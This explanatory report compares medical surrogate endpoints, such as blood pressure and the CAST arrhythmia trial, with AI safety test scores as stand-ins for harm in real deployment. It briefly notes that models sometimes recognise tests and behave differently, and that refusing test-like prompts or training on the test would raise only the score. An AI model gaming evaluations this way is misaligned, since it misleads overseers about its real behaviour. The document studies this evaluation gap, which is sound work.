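# When a few safety tests can stand in for an AI system's behaviour in every domain where it is used

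## What a surrogate endpoint is and how the idea applies to AI safety tests

A surrogate endpoint is a measure that researchers use in a clinical trial in place of the outcome that matters, because it is quicker, cheaper or safer to obtain. Blood pressure is the standard example. People take blood pressure pills to avoid strokes and heart attacks. A trial can show within months that a pill lowers blood pressure, but showing that it prevents strokes takes years and thousands of patients.

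Companies that develop AI systems make a similar substitution when they put a model through a fixed set of safety tests before releasing it. People then use the model for medical questions, tax returns, programming and many other tasks that the tests didn't cover. Someone, such as the developer, a hospital or a regulator, has to decide how much to rely on the test results for those uses. Medical researchers have faced this kind of decision for decades and have developed definitions and statistics for it.

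### Blood pressure and stroke

The *BEST (Biomarkers, EndpointS, and other Tools) Resource* (2016), a glossary by the joint Biomarker Working Group of the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) and the National Institutes of Health (NIH), defines a surrogate endpoint as something that stands in, within a clinical trial, for a direct measure of patients' wellbeing, functioning or survival. Researchers need scientific evidence that the surrogate, which is not itself a benefit, predicts one. The outcome it predicts is called the target outcome. *Reporting of surrogate endpoints in randomised controlled trial reports (CONSORT-Surrogate)* (Manyara, Davies and colleagues, 2024) defines this as the outcome of direct interest to patients, clinicians and others with a stake in the trial. Blood pressure is an example of a surrogate. Ellenberg pointed out in *Surrogate endpoints* (1993) that lowering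 it has no immediate benefit for patients, who do not move or feel better. Lowering it is valuable because it prevents strokes and heart attacks later.

A treatment effect is the difference between what happens to people who get a treatment and what would have happened to them without it. A randomised trial estimates this by assigning people to treatment or control at random and comparing the two groups. The Systolic Hypertension in the Elderly Program (SHEP), a trial published in 1991, gave 2,365 older people treatment that started with the drug chlorthalidone, gave 2,371 a placebo, and followed them for an average of four and a half years. Lassere, Johnson and colleagues (2012) report its results in *Is blood pressure reduction a valid surrogate endpoint for stroke prevention?*. The effect on the surrogate, systolic pressure (the higher of the two numbers in a blood pressure reading), was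 a fall 12.4 millimetres of mercury (mmHg) larger in the treated group than in the placebo group. The effect on the target outcome, stroke, was a relative reduction of 35%, with 106 strokes in the treated group and 163 in the placebo group, or about 4.5 against 6.9 per hundred people.

Whether blood pressure is a good surrogate depends on how closely those two effects are related. Individual-level surrogacy means that, within a single trial, patients with higher pressure go on to have more strokes. Trial-level surrogacy means that, across many trials, the treatments that lower pressure more also prevent more strokes. A measure can have either property without the other. The trial-level evidence for blood pressure and stroke is good. *Pharmacological blood pressure lowering for primary and secondary prevention of cardiovascular disease* (Adler, Agodoa and colleagues, 2021) pooled 48 trials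 with 344,716 participants and found that each 5 mmHg reduction in systolic pressure cut the risk of stroke by 13%, with larger reductions in pressure giving proportionally larger benefits.

A surrogate stands in for a particular outcome. The evidence that blood pressure stands in for stroke, for example, is much stronger than the evidence that it stands in for survival. When Lassere and colleagues repeated their analysis of 18 trials using deaths instead of strokes, they found no reduction in blood pressure large enough to predict fewer deaths, whether from cardiovascular disease or from all causes. NIH nonetheless lists blood pressure as a validated surrogate for mortality as well as for stroke and heart attack. The disagreement may partly reflect sample size, since Adler and colleagues, who had many more trials, did find a reduction in cardiovascular deaths, but of only 5% for each 5 mmHg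 reduction in blood pressure.

Researchers use surrogates mostly for practical reasons. SHEP needed 4,736 people and four and a half years to count 269 strokes, while one of the blood pressure trials that Manyara and colleagues use as an example took its main measurement after two months. Ellenberg adds that a surrogate may be less invasive to measure, and that a distant outcome like survival is noisier because patients die of unrelated causes or move on to other treatments. Manyara and colleagues cite estimates that between 20% and 78% of trials use a surrogate as their main outcome, depending on the disease and the definition. According to the FDA's *Biomarkers and Surrogate Endpoints*, 45% of new drug approvals between 2010 and 2012 were based on a surrogate. However, shorter, smaller trials reveal less about a drug's harms, and some drugs have improved a surrogate while killing patients.

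### What a safety test measures

Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents* describes an evaluation as giving an AI system an input and applying grading logic to its output. The input is a task or prompt, and the grader may be code, another AI model working from written criteria, or a person. For example, a developer might collect 500 requests for help with something dangerous, have the model answer each, and have a grader mark every answer as harmful or not. The score is the share of harmful answers. Tests of agents, which are systems that carry out work over many steps with software tools, are more complicated because the grader has to check what the agent did as well as what it wrote. In Anthropic's example, an agent reports that it has booked a flight, and the grader checks whether the reservation exists in the database.

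*Safety by Measurement* (Grey and Segerie, 2025) distinguishes tests of capability (what a model can do when pushed) from tests of propensity (what it tends to do by default). The comparison with medicine mostly concerns propensity, since the worry is how a model will behave once people are using it. In this report, the core tests are the small fixed set of safety evaluations whose scores are meant to indicate behaviour elsewhere. A deployment domain is a kind of real use with its own users, tools and stakes, such as clinical advice or agentic coding. A system change is a new model version, a fine-tune (extra training on narrower data), a new prompt or a new set of tools. The target outcome is the rate of harmful behaviour in real use in a given domain.

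A score on the core tests is harder to interpret than a blood pressure reading. Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, argues that a measured harm rate depends on the model, how the testers try to draw out harm, the scoring rule, the kind of threat they have in mind and how they sample, so the rate can change a lot while the model stays the same. *Safety Benchmarks as Measurement Instruments* (2026) reaches much the same conclusion from a crossed evaluation of five safety benchmarks. Blood pressure readings also vary with the patient's posture and the instrument, but a millimetre of mercury means the same thing in every clinic, whereas a result such as "four percent harmful" can be interpreted only alongside the test that produced it.

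Chan argues in *Evaluating Predictions of Model Behaviour* that real-world conditions probably vary too much for anyone to test them exhaustively; users keep finding prompts that no evaluator thought of. Even a modest attempt covering twenty domains, ten tool set-ups and ten languages would involve 2,000 combinations, each needing its own tasks and its own reliable grader. In principle, every change to the system would mean starting again. Some domains can't be tested before release because customers create them afterwards.

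Rarity makes misbehaviour harder to measure directly, just as it does with strokes. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, 2026), a study from OpenAI, tracked one misbehaviour that appeared in about 35 of every 100,000 responses from the company's GPT-5.4 model. At that rate, a test of 10,000 ordinary conversations would be expected to catch three or four cases.

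Developers therefore test a system in a few uses and infer how it will behave in the rest. Williams and colleagues give three reasons to distrust this inference: test suites cover too few uses, they use prompts chosen for being difficult or provocative, and models sometimes recognise that they are being tested and behave differently. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* calls the result an "evaluation gap" between pre-release tests and real-world behaviour. OpenAI acknowledged this gap in September 2026, when it added a note to its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the safety document for one of its leading models, stating that an absence of observed failures does not establish reliability across settings.

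### Mapping medicine onto AI

Schultzberg (2026), in *When Can You Ship on Evals Alone?*, takes the step that makes the medical statistics usable, which is to let each change to an AI system play the part of a clinical trial. Each change has an effect on the test score and an effect on what happens in use, and with enough changes on record one can ask whether the score effects predict the others. Schultzberg works at Spotify and has product outcomes in mind, such as whether a support agent resolves a customer's problem. Nothing in the set-up prevents the outcome from being a rate of harm. The correspondence then looks like this:

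| In medicine | For an AI system | Where the match is loose |
|---|---|---|
| Patient | A conversation or task | Test tasks and real conversations are different units |
| Treatment | A system change | A new model can alter every behaviour at once |
| Control group | The version before the change | Often everyone moves to the new version, so no control group remains |
| Trial | A release that someone measures both on the core tests and in use | Seldom randomised, and few have public results for both |
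| Surrogate endpoint | Score on the core tests | The score has no unit outside its own test, and the model may recognise the test |
| Target outcome | Rate of harmful behaviour in a domain | Usually another AI model does the judging, and harmful behaviour is not yet injury |
| Patient population | Deployment domain | Users and their requests shift from month to month |

The comparison in the top row is probably the loosest. In SHEP, researchers knew each patient's blood pressure and whether that patient had a stroke, so they could check whether one predicted the other in individual patients. An AI developer scores the model's answers to test prompts and then observes different conversations with real users. As Schultzberg notes, there is ordinarily no single unit on which to observe both, so checks that need one can't be done. Developers can still compare effects on test scores with effects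 on behaviour in real use across many changes, because both effects are measured for each change as a whole.

The lack of randomisation matters as well. If harmful answers fall after a release, the new model may deserve the credit, or the users may have started asking for different things. Williams and colleagues found that rates of misbehaviour often varied more during one model's time in service than they shifted when the next model arrived, although updates to the models' standing instructions muddy that comparison. A developer can get round the problem with an A/B test, which gives the new version to a random share of users and keeps the rest on the old one. That is a randomised trial in all but name. (AI engineers also use the word "trial" for a single attempt at a test task. In what follows it has its medical sense.)

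### Three claims that a score might support

People who cite a safety score tend to mean one of three claims, and the evidence for each differs. A comparison claim is about which of two models is safer in a domain, which a hospital choosing between two vendors needs to know. A rate claim is about how often a harm will occur in the domain. An insurer, or a regulator with a fixed limit, would want to know this. A change claim is about whether a particular change to a system made it more or less safe in the domain, a question the developer faces at every update.

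An accurate rate for every system would settle the other two claims, since one could compare the rates, but settling those claims would not give the rates. Williams and colleagues therefore score their forecasts separately for direction (whether the misbehaviour became more or less common) and for how close the predicted rate came, and they call the latter the more ambitious standard. Schultzberg also distinguishes between a test that ranks a mixed set of models as human judges would and a test whose changes in score predict the effects of individual changes. Standard validation of AI tests usually checks the ranking, or whether the grader agrees with people about single answers.

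An invented example shows how much the claims can differ. Three models, A, B and C, give clinical advice. The developer of A then adds two standing instructions, to refuse any request that mentions weapons or illegal drugs and to keep answers short.

| System | Harmful answers per 100 core-test prompts | Harmful answers per 10,000 clinical conversations |
|---|---|---|
| A | 2 | 10 |
| B | 6 | 30 |
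| C | 12 | 60 |
| A after the change | 1 | 14 |

This test is excellent for comparison claims. It puts A, B and C in the right order, and the correlation between the two columns over all four systems is 0.99. The raw score is useless for rate claims, because 2 in 100 is twenty times the real rate of 10 in 10,000. The test prompts are provocative, unlike most patients' questions. Someone could learn to divide the score by twenty, but only by using data from the domain, such as earlier measurements of A, B and C in clinical use. *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?* (2026), which reviews 210 safety benchmarks, treats translating a score into deployment risk as a separate task and gives worked examples.

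For the change claim, the test is misleading. The score halved because the test is full of requests about weapons and drugs, but harmful answers in the clinic rose by 40% because the shorter answers left out warnings about drug interactions. The score correctly orders five of the six possible pairs among the four systems. It gets the order of the old A and the new A wrong, and that is the only pair A's developer had to decide about.

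A test can also fail in the opposite way. Suppose the grader misreads the long, polite refusals of a fourth model, D, and marks about ten extra answers per hundred as harmful. D will look worse than it is compared with A or B, and any rate inferred from its score will be too high. But if the ten extra marks are present both before and after an update to D, they cancel when the developer subtracts one score from the other, so the test can still show whether the update helped. That comparison would fail if the update changed the style of the refusals.

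So it makes little sense to ask whether a safety test is valid without naming the claim and the domain. Medicine's strictest category, the validated surrogate, has the same condition. In the FDA-NIH glossary, a validated surrogate can support approval of a product "in a defined context" without further studies to demonstrate the benefit directly. Kaur similarly argues that a proxy supports claims about the real endpoint only if it predicts that endpoint in the population concerned. An equivalent rule for AI would let a developer change a system, run the core tests, and release it for clinical advice or agentic coding without testing it in those domains. What evidence would justify skipping tests in a domain, for which of the three claims, and for what kinds of system change?

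## Medical surrogates that misled, and why

### The Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial

In the 1980s American doctors gave two heart drugs, encainide and flecainide, to large numbers of patients because the drugs reduced a kind of irregular heartbeat, which served as a surrogate for the risk of death. Nobody had shown that the drugs prevented deaths. People who have survived a heart attack often have extra beats that start in the ventricles, the heart's main pumping chambers. Many of them feel nothing, but DeMets and Friedman, in *The Data Monitoring Experience in the Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial*, put the death rate among survivors with more of these beats at four times the usual level. The link also had a plausible mechanism, since an extra beat can set off ventricular fibrillation, in which the heart quivers and stops pumping. Encainide and flecainide suppressed the extra beats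 very well, so they seemed likely to prevent sudden deaths.

The belief was widespread even though earlier trials of similar drugs had not found fewer deaths. In *Consequences of the Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial*, Maloney (1989) cites the manufacturers' estimate that more than 200,000 Americans were taking one of the two drugs by April 1989, and adds that advertisements in medical journals had played down the drugs' known tendency to cause new rhythm disturbances.

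The US National Heart, Lung, and Blood Institute sponsored the Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial (CAST) to find out whether suppressing extra beats saved lives. The investigators enrolled heart attack survivors who had weakened hearts, at least six extra beats an hour, and few or no symptoms. They first tried the drugs, including a third called moricizine, on each patient and kept only those whose extra beats fell by at least 80%. Of the 2,309 people recruited by the end of March 1989, 1,727 (75%) met this threshold. The investigators then randomly assigned each of them to the drug that had worked for them or a matching placebo. This gave the theory its best chance, because every patient assigned to a drug had already improved greatly on the surrogate while taking it.

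The planners did not expect harm. They designed a one-sided test for a 30% reduction in sudden deaths, because they did not aim to prove the drugs dangerous. The independent board that monitored the results added a boundary for harm before the first patient enrolled. In September 1988 the board saw 3 sudden deaths in one group and 19 in the other. The groups were identified only by codes, and the members chose not to find out which one was taking the drugs, because 22 deaths were only about 5% of the number expected over the trial.

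The CAST investigators' *Preliminary report* (1989) gives the results as of April 1989. Of the 730 patients on encainide or flecainide, 56 (7.7%) had died, against 22 of the 725 on placebo (3.0%). The drugs were supposed to prevent deaths and cardiac arrests from arrhythmia, but there were 33 among patients taking them and 9 among those on placebo. After an average of ten months' follow-up, the board recommended stopping both drugs.

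Non-fatal problems such as fainting, heart failure and new rhythm disturbances were about equally common in the two groups, so a trial that measured only non-fatal side effects would have shown little sign of harm. The investigators could not explain how the drugs killed people. Maloney mentions that such drugs can turn harmless extra beats into a lethal rhythm, or make fibrillation easier to trigger when part of the heart is short of blood.

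Moricizine had looked slightly favourable, so the investigators continued with it in a second trial, CAST-II, and this time gave some patients a placebo during the two-week try-out period. In those two weeks, 17 patients died suddenly on moricizine and 3 on placebo, according to DeMets and Friedman. The original trial could not have detected such an early effect because every patient in its try-out period had taken an active drug.

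After the 1989 CAST result, the FDA and the manufacturers urged doctors to use encainide and flecainide only for immediately life-threatening arrhythmias. Flecainide's label still carries a boxed warning about patients with a past heart attack and a weakened heart. *Flecainide in Structural Heart Disease* (2026) argues that doctors then wrongly applied the result to many heart conditions that CAST did not study. Evidence that a surrogate fails, like evidence that it works, comes from particular patients and drugs.

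### Cholesterol, blood sugar, bone density and amyloid

In the ILLUMINATE trial, about 15,000 people at high cardiovascular risk took either atorvastatin, a standard cholesterol drug, or atorvastatin with torcetrapib. Torcetrapib raised HDL cholesterol, the "good" kind associated with less heart disease, by about 72% and lowered LDL, the harmful kind, by about a quarter. The trial ended early because more people were dying on the combination, and the final count was 93 deaths with torcetrapib and 59 without. Pfizer, the developer, abandoned the drug before it reached the market. Fleming and Powers (2012), in *Biomarkers and surrogate endpoints in clinical trials*, suggest that torcetrapib did harm by raising blood pressure, an effect unrelated to cholesterol. They also criticise researchers for trusting cholesterol measures because of their record with statins, such as atorvastatin, when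 torcetrapib belonged to a class of drug that works differently.

The FDA approved the diabetes drug rosiglitazone in 1999, and European regulators followed in 2000, based on short trials in which it lowered blood glucose and HbA1c, a measure of average glucose over the previous few months. *Surrogate endpoints in trials* (Ciani, Manyara and colleagues, 2022) describes a later trial, RECORD, which followed 4,447 patients for about six years and found no cardiovascular benefit from adding rosiglitazone to standard drugs. More patients on rosiglitazone were hospitalised with heart failure, and heart attacks may also have increased.

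Ciani and colleagues' statement that rosiglitazone left the market in 2010 is true of Europe, but in the United States the FDA restricted prescriptions instead. In 2013 the FDA decided to lift most of the restrictions, after an independent re-examination of RECORD did not confirm the higher risk of heart attack. The case is therefore less clear-cut than CAST. The evidence on heart failure held up better than the evidence on heart attacks, and Fleming and Powers, who wrote before the FDA's second look, described the danger more strongly than later evidence supports. They class HbA1c as a validated surrogate for a different outcome, diabetic damage to small blood vessels, which affects the eyes and kidneys. But they also cite ACCORD, a trial in which a treatment strategy that lowered HbA1c by a further percentage point led to more deaths.

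Doctors tried fluoride for osteoporosis because it adds mineral to bone, and denser bones usually break less. A four-year American trial published in 1990 compared sodium fluoride with placebo in 202 women with osteoporosis. Bone density in the lower spine rose by about 35% on fluoride. But the women taking it had 72 fractures outside the spine, compared with 24 in the placebo group, and no fewer spinal fractures. The FDA never approved fluoride for osteoporosis.

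Aducanumab, a drug for Alzheimer's disease, clears amyloid, a protein that builds up in patients' brains, but whether it helped patients at all was disputed. Its two main trials stopped early because a benefit to patients looked unlikely, as Manyara, Ciani and Taylor (2022) recount in *A call for better reporting of trials using surrogate primary endpoints*. Fuller data later suggested that the high dose slowed decline in one trial but not in the other. The FDA approved the drug in 2021 because it reduced amyloid. Three of the agency's advisers resigned, and Medicare, the federal health plan for older Americans, agreed to pay only for patients enrolled in trials. The manufacturer, Biogen, discontinued the drug in 2024.

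The next amyloid drug, lecanemab, did better. *Surrogate Biomarkers in Gene Therapy for Orphan Diseases* (Ayupova, Solovyeva and colleagues, 2025) reports that it gained accelerated approval in 2023 on the same surrogate and full approval after a confirmatory trial. In that trial, patients on lecanemab declined about 27% less over 18 months than patients on placebo, a difference of less than half a point on an 18-point scale. Clearing amyloid may therefore do some good, but it is still hard to say how much benefit to expect from a given reduction. A regulator would need to know that to approve the next drug on amyloid alone.

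### Three causes of failure

A surrogate can correlate with an outcome without causing it. Pregnant women with HIV who have low counts of CD4 cells, a type of immune cell, are more likely to pass the virus to their babies. Fleming and Powers explain that the amount of virus in the mother's blood drives both the low count and the transmission. Using a drug to raise the CD4 count late in pregnancy would not reduce the amount of virus, so it would not protect the baby. They make a similar point about PSA, a blood marker for prostate cancer. The tumour both produces PSA and kills the patient, so a drug could lower PSA without prolonging life. HDL cholesterol may be another example, since Ayupova and colleagues note that raising it has not consistently reduced heart disease in trials.

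In CAST, patients whose extra beats were easy to suppress had about a third fewer arrhythmic deaths than patients whose extra beats were hard to suppress, even after adjustment for differences such as age and heart function. A doctor who compared the two groups might well have credited the drugs. Only a comparison with a placebo group of equally responsive patients showed that the drugs were not the reason.

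Even a surrogate that causes the outcome can mislead if the treatment also does harm by another path. Fleming and Powers put CAST, torcetrapib and rosiglitazone in this category. Ellenberg gives an older example, the hormone drug diethylstilbestrol for prostate cancer. In trials that the US Veterans Administration ran between 1960 and 1975, high doses shrank tumours and delayed the disease, but men on a low dose or a placebo lived longer. This was almost certainly because the drug damaged the heart, which even an accurate measure of the tumour could not have shown.

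The remaining cause is that an outcome may depend on several paths, of which the surrogate captures only one. Fleming and Powers describe a Swedish trial of whooping cough vaccines in which Smith-Kline Beecham's vaccine produced more of the two antibodies that researchers regarded as leading markers of protection than Aventis Pasteur's did, but cut cases by only 58%, compared with 85%. The most likely explanation is that the Aventis vaccine contained additional components, which provoked immune responses that the two markers did not measure. Fluoride is another example, because a bone's strength depends on its structure as well as its mineral content, and a density scan mostly measures mineral content. Manyara, Ciani and Taylor suggest a similar explanation for aducanumab, that Alzheimer's disease may also harm patients in ways that don't involve amyloid.

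A surrogate that misses some of the ways a treatment works can make the treatment look worse than it is. Interferon gamma cut serious infections by 70% in people with chronic granulomatous disease, an inherited immune disorder, but had no detectable effect on the laboratory markers of bacterial killing. Researchers had seriously considered using those markers as the main outcome, to keep a trial in children small and short. If they had, they would probably have discarded an effective drug.

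The time at which a surrogate is measured also matters. Fleming and Powers describe two clot-dissolving drugs for heart attacks, reteplase and alteplase. In the first trial, good blood flow was more common on reteplase 60 minutes after treatment (51% of patients against 37%) and again at 90 minutes. But in a later trial of 15,000 patients, 30-day mortality was about the same, at 7.43% on reteplase and 7.22% on alteplase. When researchers went back to the first trial, they noticed that at 30 minutes good flow had been more common on alteplase (39% against 27%). Blood flow was on the causal path to survival, but nobody knew how much flow a patient needed, or how soon.

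### The surrogate paradox

In the worst of these cases, the surrogate gives the wrong direction for the treatment's effect on outcomes. *Criteria for surrogate end points* (Chen, Geng and Jia, 2007) named this the surrogate paradox: a treatment improves the surrogate, and better surrogate values are associated with better outcomes, yet the treatment makes outcomes worse. Simple arithmetic is enough to make all three true at once.

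Suppose that half of a group of untreated patients have an arrhythmia. Within a year, 6% of patients with the arrhythmia die, as do 2% of those without it, so overall mortality is 4%. A new drug cuts the share of patients with the arrhythmia to 20%. If the drug does nothing else, mortality should fall to 2.8% (20% of 6% plus 80% of 2%). But suppose the drug is also toxic and adds four percentage points to every patient's risk of death.

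| | No drug | Drug, as the surrogate predicts | Drug, with its toxic effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patients with arrhythmia | 50% | 20% | 20% |
| Deaths among patients with arrhythmia | 6% | 6% | 10% |
| Deaths among patients without it | 2% | 2% | 6% |
| Deaths overall | 4.0% | 2.8% | 6.8% |

The drug raises mortality from 4.0% to 6.8%, although it works as intended on the arrhythmia. The arrhythmia still passes all the usual checks for a surrogate. Among patients on the drug, those with the arrhythmia die more often than those without it, by the same four percentage points as among untreated patients. Pooling the two groups, with 1,000 patients in each, doesn't reveal the problem either, because 7.1% of patients with the arrhythmia die, compared with 4.5% of those without it.

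The drug's benefit through the surrogate is at most the drop in arrhythmia multiplied by the extra risk that arrhythmia carries, or 0.30 × 4 = 1.2 percentage points. Any toxic effect larger than that makes the drug harmful on balance. The margin is small because most patients would have survived without the drug. In CAST, only 3.0% of the placebo group died, so even if suppressing extra beats had prevented all of those deaths, a direct harm of just over three percentage points would have outweighed the benefit.

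The same pattern appeared in a real trial, the Normal Hematocrit Trial, which Fleming and Powers reanalyse. It enrolled 1,233 patients with kidney failure and compared a high dose of Epogen, a drug that stimulates the body to make red blood cells, with a standard dose. The surrogate was the haematocrit, the share of the blood that consists of red cells. Over the whole trial, patients who reached a higher haematocrit had a lower risk of death, by about 30% for each ten-point difference. The high dose raised the haematocrit, but it also raised the rate of death or heart attack by 30% (38 more patients), partly because it made blood clots more likely.

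*Incorporating Covariates into Measures of Surrogate Paradox Risk* (Shafie Khorassani, Taylor and colleagues, 2023) lists two causes of a surrogate paradox besides toxic side effects. One is confounding, where something else drives both the surrogate and the outcome, as the virus does with CD4 counts and transmission. The other arises when the treatment improves the surrogate in some patients, but the surrogate matters for survival in different patients.

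Here is an invented example of that last possibility. Of 1,000 patients, 800 are sturdy and die at a rate of 1% whether or not they have an arrhythmia. The other 200 are frail, and die at a rate of 20% with an arrhythmia and 5% without. Half of each group has an arrhythmia at the start, so 33 patients would be expected to die. A drug cuts the arrhythmia rate among the sturdy from 50% to 10% but raises it among the frail from 50% to 70%. The overall rate drops from 50% to 22%, an excellent result on the surrogate, but expected deaths rise from 33 to 39. The drug has no hidden toxicity. Deaths rise because more frail patients have arrhythmias, while the reduction among the sturdy doesn't change their death rate.

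*Developing retinal biomarkers of neurological disease* sets out three questions to ask before trusting a surrogate, which the statistician Tyler VanderWeele based on these possibilities. Might the treatment harm patients by a route that bypasses the surrogate? Might the association between surrogate and outcome be due to confounding? Might the treatment change the surrogate in different people from those whose outcome depends on it? Answering "probably not" to all three gives more reason for confidence, but the answers are matters of judgement. Many cardiologists would probably have answered that way about encainide in 1987, after a pilot study of about 500 patients had found no major toxicity.

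### Surrogates that held

Blood pressure has survived this kind of scrutiny better than most surrogates, at least as a stand-in for stroke, partly because of the amount and type of evidence behind it. In 2005 an FDA advisory committee reviewed randomised trials, with about 500,000 patients in total, that measured both blood pressure and cardiovascular events. Fleming and Powers stress that the analysts examined each class of drug separately, including diuretics, beta-blockers and calcium channel blockers, because each class could have had its own side effects that blood pressure would not reflect. Effects on blood pressure predicted effects on stroke very well, effects on heart attacks less well and effects on heart failure poorly.

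Two surrogates for HIV disease have performed differently. The virus causes the illness, so viral load, the amount of virus in the blood, is close to the start of the causal path. Ayupova and colleagues call reductions in viral load a reliable predictor of slower progression to AIDS. The CD4 count is further along the path and was a worse surrogate. Ellenberg cites a large placebo-controlled trial in people without symptoms, in which the drug zidovudine affected CD4 counts but not disease progression or deaths.

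Fleming and Powers are more cautious about viral load than Ayupova and colleagues. They rank it one level below a validated surrogate, as "reasonably likely" to predict a benefit, and only when the reduction is large and lasting and the drug has no unacceptable side effects. They attach a similar safety condition even to blood pressure. This seems right, given the arithmetic above. Even when a surrogate is very close to the cause of the disease, researchers still have to look for harms elsewhere.

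The successful surrogates lie on the main causal path to the outcome and, especially for blood pressure, have a long record of randomised trials with drugs that work in different ways. Extra heartbeats were strongly correlated with death, and a plausible mechanism linked the two, but they had no such record of trials.

### How much surrogates overstate benefits

Famous failures are a poor guide to how often surrogates mislead, because people remember the drugs that killed patients. Ciani and colleagues cite a broader study, which some of them published in 2013, comparing trials whose main outcome was a surrogate with trials whose main outcome mattered directly to patients. It found a ratio of odds ratios of 1.46. An odds ratio is the odds of an event in the treated group divided by the odds in the control group. If treatment multiplied the odds of a good result by 1.2 in the trials with patient-relevant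 outcomes, a ratio of 1.46 would mean that it multiplied them by about 1.75 in the surrogate trials.

The 95% confidence interval runs from 1.05 to 2.04, so the true exaggeration could be slight or very large. The two sets of trials also tested different treatments, and some of the gap may be unavoidable, since researchers choose surrogates partly because treatments move them easily. The gap can still mislead anyone who reads a surrogate result as a result for patients. In a review of 626 trials published in 2005 and 2006, 17% used a surrogate as their main outcome, and only about a third of those reports addressed whether the surrogate was valid.

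### The same causes in AI systems

Each cause of failure has a counterpart in AI safety testing. A model's score on the core tests may not be on the causal path to good behaviour. The two might be correlated because careful developers produce models that both score well and behave well in use, but an instruction to refuse anything resembling a test prompt would improve only the score. Training a model on the test itself would be an extreme case. A system change may also do harm by another path. In the invented example of clinical model A, the developer reduced harmful answers on the test but also made replies too short to include warnings about drug interactions. Finally, the core tests may capture only one of several paths to harm. A test of whether a model refuses dangerous requests doesn't measure how often it gives a patient the wrong dose or deletes a customer's files while trying to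 help.

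## Individual-level surrogacy

### Prentice's criteria

A trial that records both the surrogate and the target outcome for every patient can reveal some of these failures. In the 1980s most definitions of a surrogate required little more than a correlation between the two and a biological reason to expect one. Prentice (1989), in *Surrogate Endpoints in Clinical Trials*, proposed the stricter rule that a test of whether treatments differ on the surrogate must also be a valid test of whether they differ on the target outcome. Researchers who found no difference on the surrogate could then conclude that there was none on the outcome.

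Statisticians usually break this rule into four conditions, which *Carotid intimal-media thickness as a surrogate for cardiovascular disease events* lists. Z is the treatment, S is the surrogate, T is the target outcome, and P(T | S) is the distribution of outcomes among patients with a given surrogate value.

1. The treatment affects the surrogate: P(S | Z) ≠ P(S).
2. The treatment affects the target outcome: P(T | Z) ≠ P(T).
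3. The surrogate predicts the target outcome: P(T | S) ≠ P(T).
4. Among patients with the same surrogate value, the outcome no longer depends on the treatment: P(T | S, Z) = P(T | S).

The last condition is often called Prentice's criterion, and the argument rests on it. Take a yes-or-no outcome such as death within a year. The death rate in each treatment group is an average of the death rates at each surrogate value, weighted by how many patients in the group have that value:

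P(T = 1 | Z) = Σ P(T = 1 | S = s, Z) × P(S = s | Z), summed over all values s.

If Prentice's criterion holds, the first factor is the same in both groups. If the treatment doesn't change the surrogate, the second factor is the same too, so the death rates must be equal. Inferring a change in deaths from a change in the surrogate also requires that the surrogate predict death and that increases in some patients' risk don't exactly offset decreases in others'.

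Prentice's criterion is harder to meet than a correlation because it requires the treatment to affect the outcome only through the surrogate. The hypothetical arrhythmia drug from the previous section fails it because, among patients with an arrhythmia, 6% die without the drug and 10% die with it.

Prentice worked through an example in which researchers judge breast cancer screening by counting diagnoses of advanced cancer instead of waiting for deaths. For this substitution to work, screened and unscreened women without advanced cancer must have the same risk of dying of breast cancer, so "advanced" has to cover nearly every tumour that might kill. The risk must also be the same among women with advanced cancer, so the category can't be so broad that screening catches milder cases within it. It is hard for one definition to meet both requirements.

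Whether a surrogate meets the criterion also depends on the treatments being compared. Prentice thought blood pressure might work as a surrogate for heart disease in comparisons of blood pressure drugs, but probably not in comparisons of cholesterol drugs.

### Why passing the test proves little

To test the criterion, researchers estimate the treatment effect with and without adjusting for the surrogate, and check whether the adjusted effect is zero. Freedman, Graubard and Schatzkin (1992), in *Statistical Validation of Intermediate Endpoints for Chronic Diseases*, did this for cholestyramine, a cholesterol-lowering drug, using a trial of 3,806 middle-aged men. After the first year, 168 men on placebo (8.8%) and 130 on the drug (6.9%) had a heart attack or died of coronary heart disease. The treatment effect on the log-odds scale was −0.261, or 23% lower odds. Adjusting for the men's cholesterol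 one year into the trial shrank the effect to −0.131, or 12% lower odds, and it was no longer statistically significant (p = 0.3).

The adjusted effect had a standard error of 0.134, which gives a 95% confidence interval from about −0.39 to 0.13. Cholesterol met the criterion because that interval includes zero, but the interval also includes direct effects larger than the drug's total estimated effect. Other things being equal, a surrogate passes this test more easily in a small trial than in a large one, because the interval is wider. Freedman and colleagues thought it rather weak to say only that the data were consistent with the criterion.

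Some researchers have nevertheless treated a non-significant result as meeting the criterion. *Short-Term Relapse Quantitation as a Fully Surrogate Endpoint for Long-Term Sustained Progression*, a study of multiple sclerosis, does this when the adjusted effect is "statistically insignificant", but it also uses three other measures. *Developing retinal biomarkers of neurological disease* suggests that Prentice's criteria are better at excluding poor surrogates than at validating good ones, and adds that the criteria can't rule out the surrogate paradox.

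### The proportion of the effect explained

Freedman and colleagues proposed estimating how much of the treatment effect the surrogate explains. If β is the treatment effect and β_S is the effect after adjusting for the surrogate, the proportion explained is

PE = 1 − β_S / β.

The estimated proportion of cholestyramine's benefit explained by cholesterol is 1 − (−0.131 / −0.261) = 0.498, or about half. The 95% confidence interval ran from 0.07 to 5.91, so the data showed that cholesterol explained some of the benefit, but the share could have been anywhere from 7% to all of it.

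The estimate was imprecise because the treatment effect was only 2.1 standard errors from zero. Freedman and colleagues calculated that, even when a surrogate explains the whole effect, a trial otherwise like this one with a treatment effect of two standard errors has a 39% chance of showing that the surrogate explains at least half. With four standard errors, that chance rises to 92%, but the chance of showing that it explains at least three quarters is just 25%. Since standard errors shrink with the square root of the sample size, reaching four would have required about 13,000 men.

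A proportion of 5.91 makes no sense, and noise only partly explains it. In the arrhythmia example, suppressing arrhythmias prevents 1.2 deaths per hundred patients. The table keeps that benefit fixed and varies the drug's other effects.

| Direct effect on deaths per 100 patients (β_S) | Total effect on deaths per 100 patients (β) | Proportion explained |
|---|---|---|
| −1.2 (a second benefit) | −2.4 | 0.5 |
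| 0 | −1.2 | 1 |
| +0.2 (slight toxicity) | −1.0 | 1.2 |
| +1.0 | −0.2 | 6 |
| +4.0 (the original example) | +2.8 | −0.43 |

The "proportion" exceeds 1 when toxicity cancels part of the benefit, and turns negative when toxicity outweighs it. A researcher looking for a value near 1 might well accept a drug with a value of 1.2, even though it has a hidden toxic effect.

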